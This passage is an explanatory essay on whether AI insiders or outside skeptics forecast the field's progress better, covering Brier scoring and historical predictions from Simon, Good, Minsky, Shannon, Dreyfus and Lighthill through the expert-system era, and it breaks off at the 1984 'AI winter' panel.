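# Did AI Insiders or Outside Skeptics Predict the Field's Progress Better?

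## Who counts as an insider, and how a forecast is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people. Its founders named it in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and people have forecast its progress ever since. Some forecasters build AI systems, while others work in philosophy, physics, economics or journalism, and many of these outsiders have argued that the builders promise too much. Enough of the forecast dates have now passed to check whether the insiders or the outside skeptics did better.

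Insiders and outside skeptics have both made forecasts that were decades off. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He made the prediction in a talk written with his fellow pioneer Allen Newell, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. That same year Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen player of the board game Go, told a reporter that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go. Google's AlphaGo defeated the Go master Lee Se-dol in 2016, about eighty years sooner than Hut's forecast if one takes the hundred years at face value. The reporter asked Hut for a reaction, and the Deccan Herald reprinted his answer: "I was way off, clearly, with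 my prediction."

### Insiders, outsiders and generalists

An insider is someone who does AI research, builds AI systems, or leads an AI company. Everyone else is an outsider. Insiders and outsiders can each expect fast or slow progress, and the old forecasts that Luke Muehlhauser (2016) collected for the foundation Open Philanthropy include all four combinations. Simon and Hut fit the usual picture of a hopeful insider and a doubtful outsider.

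Simon was an inside optimist. The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good was an outside optimist who guessed in 1962 that by 1978 a machine would be clever enough to design a better machine, and that science would then advance explosively. An inside skeptic is an AI researcher who expects slower progress than most colleagues or doubts the prevailing method. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the Dartmouth workshop, was an inside skeptic on both counts. He told a 1961 panel that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed then, and he wrote two years later that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The best-known outside skeptic of the period was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation.

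The line between insiders and outsiders is not sharp. Good published on thinking machines for a decade, and Shannon is famous for other work, so a slightly different definition would reclassify either of them. "Skeptic" is also relative, because an outside skeptic argues that AI will progress more slowly than its builders say, and their claims change from decade to decade.

Generalist forecasters belong in a separate category from insiders and skeptics. Tournament organizers choose them for accuracy on many subjects, such as elections, prices and wars, and do not require them to know anything about AI. Those with top records in earlier tournaments are called superforecasters. They are outside the field, but they were not chosen for doubting it, so counting them as outside skeptics would credit or blame Dreyfus's camp for results it had no part in. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025)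 gives some reason to expect them to do well. It summarizes research on other subjects as showing that superforecasters consistently beat the pooled guess of a crowd, while experts are often poor forecasters in their own area. It is less clear whether this carries over to AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that good results on short-term questions do not guarantee accuracy about events without precedent.

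### What a forecast is about

People who seem to disagree about AI are often forecasting different things. One person predicts when a machine will first do a particular task. Another claims that a method has limits, for instance that no amount of extra computing power will get a certain kind of program to understand language. A third doubts that a system will do the task reliably, day after day, for people who depend on it. Many economists and investors care mainly about commercial or social effects, such as profits, jobs and productivity.

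A technology's economic effects can lag its capabilities by decades. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took another two to four decades to rise, as Sarma and colleagues recount. So a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Even the people using a tool can misjudge how much it helps them. In a 2025 trial by the testing group METR, experienced programmers worked 19% slower with the AI coding tools of the time but believed they had worked 20% faster.

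Chess offers a clearer example, because two predictions by the Scottish chess master David Levy can now be checked. In 1968 he bet John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, that no computer would beat him within ten years, and the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that he won in 1978. In 1973 Levy also wrote that an electronic world champion was an idea for science fiction. He had seen little conceptual progress in chess programs over two decades and concluded that they would stall. He was right about the ten years but wrong about the limits of the method. Programs kept improving with much the same method, searching ahead through possible moves, as machines got faster. One beat Levy by four games to none in 1989, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov eight years later. Other experts had also been unsure. At a computing conference in 1984, a panel could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat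 the best human player.

### Scoring a probability

Levy's bet could only be won or lost. Most forecasters are less sure than that, and a probability lets them put a number on how sure they are. The usual way to grade such numbers comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between the probability and what happened, squaring it, and averaging over all the forecasts. For yes-or-no questions the modern version is

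$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - o_i)^2$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's.)

The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose that an event really has probability $p$ and the forecaster states $q$. The score to expect is

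$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster can't change the last term. The other is zero only when $q = p$, so stating too much or too little confidence worsens the expected score. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to get a better score by putting down only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself."

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them occur. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that the forecasters were not calibrated, since it rained only about half the time when they gave rain a chance of 80% or more. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. In Brier's worked example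 of ten days, three of them wet, saying 30% every day would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts separated wet days from dry ones fairly well and got a better score of about 0.10.

A score therefore means little without something to compare it with. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus end in "yes." A person who knew only that could answer 30% to every question and score better than someone who always answered 50%.

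In an invented example of the scoring arithmetic, Ines, an AI builder, and Paul, a skeptic, both forecast the same three events in January for the coming year.

| Event by December | Happened? | Ines | Squared gap | Paul | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program wins gold at a named mathematics contest | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.36 |
| A driverless taxi service opens in Rome | No | 90% | 0.81 | 10% | 0.01 |
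| A named court accepts a machine translation unchecked | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Brier score | | | 0.33 | | 0.24 |

Ines was on the right side of 50% twice and Paul only once, but Paul has the better score because her near-certainty that the taxis would open added more error than her other two forecasts combined. Paul's 0.24 is barely better than the score for answering 50% to every question. Three questions are far too few to show which of them forecasts better: if the taxis had opened, Ines would have scored 0.06 and Paul 0.51.

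Now suppose that their friend Ruth says AI will change mathematics before long, but that real understanding is a long way off. Nobody can score her forecast, because she has given no date, no probability, and no test for "change" or "understanding." In December she can claim to have been right whatever happened. Many real forecasts are like Ruth's, and even dated ones usually lack a probability. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that one person who "predicts" AI for a certain year may mean that it is more likely than not by then, while another may mean that it is almost certain. Simon did not give a probability for his chess forecast, which would score 1.00 if he meant it as a certainty and 0.36 if he meant 60%. For most of AI's history, we can only grade forecasts as hits or misses and count how many years off they were.

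### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters can also differ in how they reason. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, but the book took eight more. After collecting the estimates, Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years.

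The first set of estimates came from the inside view: the team looked at its own plan and its own progress so far. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which sets the details aside and asks how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blame overoptimistic forecasts on the inside view, since it ties a prediction to plans and scenarios. (Kahneman himself calls the close match in the textbook case a fluke.)

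These two terms are easy to confuse with insider and outsider. Fox was clearly an insider, yet he alone knew the record of other teams, though he hadn't thought to use it until someone asked. An AI researcher can take the outside view, and a philosopher who argues from the details of how a program works is taking the inside view. Some writers have since stretched the terms so far that others propose dropping both, as the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes. The narrow sense is still useful, but forecasters have to decide which cases count as similar, and that is hard. A skeptic can cite the missed dates that followed Simon's talk, while an optimist can cite the games that computers won after people thought they couldn't. Both are taking the outside view, but they get opposite answers.

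### Judging old forecasts

Striking forecasts are more likely to survive than dull ones, so the old forecasts we can check are not typical of what people predicted or believed. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no prediction of how fast the field would move. He thinks it possible that most early researchers were more doubtful than Simon but had less reason to say so in print. Skeptics' forecasts are selected in the same way, since "a hundred years" is more quotable than "a few decades, perhaps." Some of the famous quotes may not be real. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald."

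Knowing how things turned out also distorts judgment. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran three experiments in which people who knew the outcome of past events tended to see it as more or less inevitable. PSNet's summary of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005) calls this tendency "creeping determinism." The results are less secure than their fame suggests, since FORRT's entry on the paper, part of a public record of replication studies, lists one successful replication and two failures. Still, anyone reading Dreyfus now has reason to worry about hindsight. Muehlhauser was impressed by the 1965 report, but he admits he will never know how it would have struck him without the next fifty years in mind.

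Deadlines also complicate scoring, because an optimist who gives no date can never be proved wrong. At the 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A skeptic who says "not yet" can be proved wrong, but may be right many times first. Someone who had announced every January from 1957 that no computer would beat the world chess champion in a match that year would have been right forty times in a row before being wrong in 1997.

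The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a parable about a volcanic island. Advisers who always say the volcano is not erupting have a better record than honest advisers, who sometimes raise false alarms. The queens promote the advisers with the better record, and by the time the volcano erupts, nobody at court is still checking the lava.

The Brier score does not solve this problem. Suppose forecasters give the probability each January that an event will happen that year, and it happens in the twentieth year. Someone who says 0% every time ends with a score of 0.050. Someone who says 5% for the first fifteen years and 40% for the last five ends with 0.052, which is slightly worse because lower scores are better, even though this person saw the event coming. To give them any credit, a judge has to look beyond the average score to how many years off each forecaster was and whether their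 probabilities rose before the event.

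## Published forecasts from 1955 to 1973

The first forecast about AI is in the document that gave the field its name, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (August 1955). In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for two months and ten people to study how machines might use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these by working together for a summer.

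The 1955 Dartmouth proposal predicted a "significant advance" in one summer, which is more modest than its reputation suggests and too vague to score. Muehlhauser quotes McCarthy, one of the organizers, as saying fifty years later that the workshop fell short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than they had thought. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the workshop as a case study, and Armstrong's own verdict is "very wrong." This seems harsh on the prediction about one summer, but fair to the belief behind it, that the kind of formal model that had worked elsewhere would soon work for language and abstraction. That belief was not foolish in 1955, because computers already did long calculations that had taken skilled people, and nobody yet had reason to think that understanding a simple English sentence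 would be much harder.

The organizers also granted that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of them. The IBM 701, which the organizer Nathaniel Rochester had helped design, had about nine kilobytes of memory.

### Simon and Newell's four forecasts

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of a talk that Simon gave at a banquet of operations researchers on November 14, 1957, two years after the proposal. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, one would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also expected that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs, or of statements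 about what programs are like. He warned, in a passage that Conversable Economist reproduces, that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few."

None of the four had come true by 1967. The chess forecast came true with Deep Blue's win in 1997.

Simon's predicted theorem took at least as long. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) examined the best candidate of the time, a proof by Herbert Gelernter's geometry program. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised it as a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. But Pappus had published the same proof around the year 300, and the theorem, that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, comes near the beginning of Euclid. A better candidate came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. A person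 had posed the conjecture, however, so the program proved it without discovering it. By 2026 AI systems had both found and proved major new results, so on a strict reading Simon's forecast was nearly sixty years late.

The music forecast has no clear fulfillment date because Simon did not name the critics who would judge the music. In the same talk, he mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was composing in the style of Palestrina, and that a competent judge had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. By the 1990s, a program by the composer David Cope was writing imitations of Bach that some listeners mistook for Bach's own work, and a lenient judge might consider the forecast fulfilled by then. The forecast about psychology is still false. Psychologists adopted the vocabulary of information processing, but most of their theories are neither programs nor statements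 about programs.

Other builders gave shorter deadlines, which failed sooner. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. In 1957 the translation researcher Erwin Reifler expected a device that could read a whole printed page at a glance in about two years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions in the field, quoted this one in 1959 and gave a more cautious estimate of five years for a reliable print reader. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, still expected machines to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript. Dreyfus gathered these examples to support his case against the field, so they don't establish how often insiders were wrong, but they do show that some insiders could have learned from failed forecasts well before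 1967.

### What Simon meant by "any work"

Simon's most quoted forecast is from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." He was discussing whether machines would manage corporations, and his argument relied on comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but clears rubble only twice as fast. If there are too few machines for both jobs, they should do the accounts and leave the rubble to people. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some unstructured problem solving and some face-to-face service.

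Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it unclear whether Simon was talking about human-level AI. But the context may not help Simon much, because comparative advantage explains why people would still have work even if machines could do everything. Simon also began the famous sentence with "technologically" and the next one with "economically." On this reading, he made one forecast about capability, which had failed by 1980, and a separate one about employment, which was rather good. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) contrasts the essay with Simon's better-known predictions and finds that it holds up remarkably well.

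### Dates for a thinking machine

I. J. Good, the outside optimist of the period, kept publishing new dates, which show how his views changed. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his guess was 1978. He argued that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but getting from the baby to Newton would add only a small percentage. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

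In 1965 Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. In 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. He was not forecasting quite the same thing each time, but his central date moved sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970, and even the latest year in his last range, 2004, passed without such a machine. To his credit, Good gave ranges, and once came close to giving a probability. "More probable than not" means anything above 50%, so that forecast's Brier score is between 0.25 and 1.

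Minsky's forecasts became more confident during the 1960s. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime." This had not happened when he died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, with few areas of intellect still beyond machines. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by the late 1990s, but it did not.

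McCarthy's early expectations are known only at second hand. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was telling a journalist that it would take five to 500 years, and that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project." A range that wide was almost certain to be right, but it was no help in planning research. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had been almost as cautious in 1960. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners until then, perhaps for 15 years, though he added that the period "may be 10 or 500."

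### The quotation in *Life*

In 1970, *Life* attributed to Minsky the most extreme forecast of the period, three to eight years, and there is some evidence that he made it. The reporter, Brad Darrach, wrote that he had checked the timetable with other AI researchers, and that many thought it a little wishful and asked for 15 years. The quotation is also consistent with Minsky's 1967 statement.

The evidence against the quotation is stronger. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared, and decades later he told an interviewer that Darrach had made the quotation up. The computer scientist Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach wrote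 that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's memory is not fully reliable either. He recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing it before 1981. Darrach also claimed that everyone he asked agreed such a machine was coming, whereas a 1972 survey found computer scientists widely split on the date. Darrach is too unreliable a witness for the quotation to count against Minsky, whose 1967 forecast failed regardless.

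### Pierce, Taube and Shannon

John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director who asked Minsky how long he would have to wait, began his 1961 lecture by admitting he was not an expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static, meaning that Pierce was judging AI by the computers and practices of the day. Pierce answered McCarthy's points one by one and said he was not at all converted. Minsky went further than McCarthy, saying it still seemed possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704.

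Computers improved enormously, as McCarthy expected, and the wait was as long as Pierce feared. But Pierce declined to make a forecast, saying he did not know what would happen, so he can't get credit for predicting a date.

Mortimer Taube, a librarian who in 1961 published one of the first books against AI, had a much weaker case. He argued that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem states, roughly, that any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements of arithmetic unprovable. Muehlhauser objects that brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is hard to see why a machine couldn't be. Taube would have needed to show that people are free of the limit the theorem puts on rules. He also argued that translation needs intuition, which computers can't have, but gave little reason for this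 beyond Gödel's theorem. In his fourth chapter he seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, while admitting that some programs had learned to play games like checkers. Taube was right that the machines of his day were nowhere near human intelligence, but his argument for this was bad.

Claude Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by the early 1960s he had become one of the most careful forecasters in the field. In 1961 he envisioned a new type of computer in which no single component has a simple, easily described function and groups of components share the work. This description fits modern neural networks fairly well. They are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples, although they run on ordinary digital computers. Shannon also expected circuits to shrink dramatically within a decade, and they did.

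In 1963 Shannon wrote that first-rate translation would require machines to have at least a primitive notion of meaning, and that this might take "some time and significant innovation." He called the simulation of nerve cells an important line of research with a long-range future, but did not expect spectacular results from it in the next decade or two. Both forecasts were right. His hope that rule-of-thumb programming like Simon's would make remarkable advances in ten or twenty years is harder to grade. He rarely gave exact dates, but "the next decade or two" is definite enough to check, and few others on either side made forecasts that were both checkable and correct.

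### Machine translation

Early hopes failed most visibly in machine translation. By 1964, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it over ten years. Researchers had quickly got word-by-word dictionaries working, and many thought a full system would soon follow. Bar-Hillel, who worked in the field, came to believe that good automatic translation was impossible.

Bar-Hillel's best-known example is a story about a boy who finds his toy box. It includes the sentence "The box was in the pen," and readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. A computer would need to know the sizes of things, and people know so many facts that supplying them all was "utterly chimerical." He correctly identified what the programs of 1960 lacked, but he was wrong about imaginable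 programs, since today's language models handle the sentence easily. He also believed that no machine would consistently translate well unless it could learn, and the systems that now translate well do learn from huge amounts of text.

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which Pierce chaired, reported to the US government that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect." The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. ALPAC was right about the immediate prospect and, unlike Bar-Hillel, did not say "never" in that finding.

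### Dreyfus's case against the programs of the 1960s

Hubert Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. RAND hired Hubert as a philosophical consultant to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon led there, and according to Brey (2001), he judged it to be completely on the wrong track. Dreyfus saw game playing, problem solving and translation follow the same pattern of quick success on simple tasks, then bold claims, then unexpected difficulty. Pattern recognition had also stalled, he wrote, though without any easy early successes. He argued that people use three abilities the programs lacked to avoid these difficulties, rather than searching faster to overcome them.

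He called one of these fringe consciousness, which means taking account of things without attending to them. In a transcript that Simon had published, a chess player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves believed that players consider far fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus thought this player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn.

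The second ability Dreyfus described was telling what is essential in a problem. A program from Simon's group planned logic proofs by setting inessential steps aside, but the programmers had already sorted the system's twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought that sorting was the part that took insight. The third ability was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means a different distance when said to a child in a crowd than when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and listeners interpret it only as precisely as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought that recognizing a face or a painter's style required all three abilities together.

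Dreyfus pointed out in 1965, two years before Simon's deadline, that no program could play chess even at amateur level. A ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. Dreyfus expected computers to make only limited progress, because the possible continuations multiply too fast to search and nobody had found a way to discard the bad ones without losing some good ones. He acknowledged that this objection was only practical, since a machine could in principle calculate every line. He also predicted that a person who picked out the interesting positions and left the calculation to a machine would be a formidable opponent, and after 1997 such teams did play very strong chess.

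In 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, beat Dreyfus at chess. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, wrote that the machine had won effortlessly while Dreyfus's paper was still in press. One lost game has little bearing on Dreyfus's account of how people play chess, but it does count against his suggestion, two years earlier, that programs might be close to their limit. Simon, though, had expected a computer to beat the world champion by the end of 1967, and a win over Dreyfus fell far short of that.

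### Methods and machines

Dreyfus made one claim about the methods of the 1960s and another about digital computers in general. He was right about the first, that step-by-step search through explicit symbols and rules would stall on language, perception and everyday problems. Progress in those areas eventually came mostly from programs that learn from examples. Dreyfus had noted that people pick up such skills from examples, but he listed the "kind of program" for these activities as "none."

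Dreyfus's general claim was that these activities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort," of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. This is false, since language models run on digital computers. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, who he thinks was careless with words and often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one that used the programming methods of the day. This reading fits Dreyfus's admissions that nobody could fix a limit to how closely clever programs might approximate human results, and that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, though never in practice. But it does not fit his statements that the digital computer lacks tolerance of ambiguity "by definition" and that nobody could yet do anything directly toward building intelligent machines, or the title of the 1972 book he expanded the report into, *What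 Computers Can't Do*.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, thought Dreyfus almost always got his facts wrong and took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. His best objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and never asked what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory had no number "between 'twenty' and 'enormous.'" Later progress has supported Papert on this point. But the optimists had not dealt with the question of capacity either. The Dartmouth organizers had played down hardware in 1955, and in 1961 Minsky was still placing bets on the IBM 704.

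Papert did worse on the state of the field. He insisted that it was not stagnating, and that amateurs were mistaking the shift to specialized technical problems for a lack of progress. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, most AI researchers had concluded within a few years that general intelligence was much harder to achieve than the founders had supposed.

### Was Dreyfus right?

Muehlhauser concluded that Dreyfus's critique of 1960s methods was largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons." He had expected to conclude the opposite, partly because he doubted that a philosopher who had written a dissertation on Heidegger would have much to offer. The historian Pamela McCorduck's much harsher account had also left him with the impression that Dreyfus argued poorly and knew little about the state of AI, and that researchers were right to ignore him. Brey notes that Newell and Simon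 also criticized Dreyfus's report vigorously. When Muehlhauser read Dreyfus for himself, he found that AI researchers had hardly responded, and that those who did often misrepresented claims that anyone could check in the original.

*Dreyfus's Artificial Alchemy*, a case study by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, takes a position between these views. It calls Dreyfus's predictions astoundingly prescient for 1965 but faults him for pushing them to extremes and for not foreseeing that researchers would find new methods. It also argues that readers in 1965 had good reason to doubt him, since he had no relevant expertise and was contradicting people who did. One commenter on the case study compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock because he answered "never" to everything. A reader of the longer paper objected that Dreyfus was picked because he turned out to be partly right.

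Both objections are good reasons not to treat Dreyfus as evidence that outsiders generally forecast well. But the stopped-clock comparison is unfair to his 1965 report, because he did not give the same answer for every task. He judged that computers could handle checkers, simple logic and reading typed pages, could manage chess and Go only to a small extent, and could not handle ordinary language at all. He was wrong about the last two groups, but he was right to rank language as harder than chess and Go, which computers mastered in that order before they could use language well.

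### The Lighthill report

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university research. He concluded that the field had delivered far less than its researchers had promised. He blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion, the multiplying of possibilities that Dreyfus had described in chess, which made methods that worked on small problems fail on realistic ones. He reported that respected scientists had written to him of an all-purpose machine intelligence as a possibility for the 1980s and of machines more intelligent than people by 2000, and he rightly doubted both dates.

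The council published Lighthill's report together with replies from researchers, including Donald Michie of Edinburgh, who defended machine intelligence as a field of its own. McCarthy made a similar point in a review the following year, writing that Lighthill had judged AI by its use for automation and for the study of the brain, and had overlooked the study of problem solving for its own sake. He also conceded that much AI work consisted of getting a computer to do something new and announcing it, with little attention to the mechanism behind it. Their defenses of the field were reasons to keep funding the research, but they did not support the dates researchers had forecast. The British government ended support for AI at all but two universities and restored the money about a decade later.

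### Dates and reasons

| Forecaster | Position | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth organizers, 1955 | Insiders | A significant advance in one summer | Too vague to score |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Inside optimists | World chess champion by 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Inside optimists | Important new theorem by 1967 | 1996 on a lenient reading, the 2020s on a strict one |
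| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Inside optimists | Music that critics value by 1967 | Perhaps the 1990s; no agreed test |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Inside optimists | Most psychological theories tied to programs by 1967 | Still false |
| Simon, 1960 | Inside optimist | Machines capable of any work by 1980 | Wrong |
| Good, 1959 to 1970 | Outside optimist | Various dates from 1972 to 2004 | All missed |
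| Minsky, 1967 | Inside optimist | AI substantially solved within a generation | Wrong |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Inside skeptic | High-quality automatic translation is impossible | Right for decades, then wrong |
| Shannon, 1961 and 1963 | Inside skeptic | Smarter-than-human machines far off; translation needs new ideas | Right |
| Taube, 1961 | Outside skeptic | Gödel's theorem rules out machine intelligence | The argument fails |
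| Pierce, 1961 | Outside skeptic | Doubts, but no forecast | Cannot be scored |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Expert committee | No general scientific translation in immediate prospect | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Outside skeptic | The methods of the day will stall | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Outside skeptic | Digital computers cannot handle ordinary language | Wrong |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Outside skeptic | Doubted general machine intelligence by the 1980s | Right |

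The skeptics did better on dates, but most of them named none and so could not be wrong. The optimists missed every checkable date, usually by decades, including Simon and Minsky inside the field and Good outside it. The record on reasons is mixed. Dreyfus and Shannon understood best why the programs of the time would stall, and Bar-Hillel gave the best explanation for translation programs. McCarthy and Papert were right that people shouldn't judge all future computers by the ones that existed then. Shannon, an insider, has the best record overall.

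Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have shared the optimism at the time if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. He thinks that after more than 40 hours of serious study he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce.

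## Published forecasts from 1974 to 2011

After the failed forecasts of the 1960s, few researchers predicted when machines would match humans in general ability. The search Muehlhauser relied on found only three such forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The promises of the early 1980s were mostly commercial: programs would soon do the work of doctors, geologists and engineers, one specialty at a time, and companies would pay well for them.

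### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

An expert system gives advice on one subject by applying if-then rules. Programmers worked out hundreds or thousands of these rules in conversation with human experts, according to the Computer History Museum's exhibit text *Expert Systems* (1985). A simplified rule for assembling a computer might be, "If the order includes a disk drive and no cabinet has room for it, add a cabinet." The program applies one rule after another, each conclusion setting off more rules, until it has an answer.

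R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation, did this job for customers' orders. According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988 DuPont had 100 expert systems saving an estimated $10 million a year in total, or about $100,000 each, so R1 was far from typical. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

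In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. One target was a program that could translate with 90% accuracy from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of wealth, that Japan could come to dominate computing with machines that reasoned about knowledge, and that the United States needed a national effort of its own. Feigenbaum had helped build some of the first expert systems and had co-founded companies that sold them, so he had expertise and a stake in the outcome. Japan's plan led American firms to form a research consortium and was part of the reason Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

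The Japanese project completed its ten-year term in 1992, having spent about $400 million. Its engineers had built fast parallel computers for logic programs, but not the planned systems that could converse or translate. Hardly any company wanted the computers, because ordinary workstations could by then run the same kinds of software for less. Workstations had already ruined the American market for specialized AI computers in 1987, and many expert-system companies closed over the next few years. Expert systems were expensive to maintain because their rules had to be rewritten whenever the business changed, and they failed abruptly on cases that no rule covered. They could save money, as their promoters had predicted, but they did not spread as far as the promoters expected.

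### The "AI winter" panel

The best-known warning came from inside the field. At AI researchers' national convention in Austin, Texas, in August 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel on whether expectations had run too high. Some exhibitors at the convention were selling expert systems, and a reporter writing for the Alicia Patterson Foundation found a brochure there that read, "We've built a better brain."

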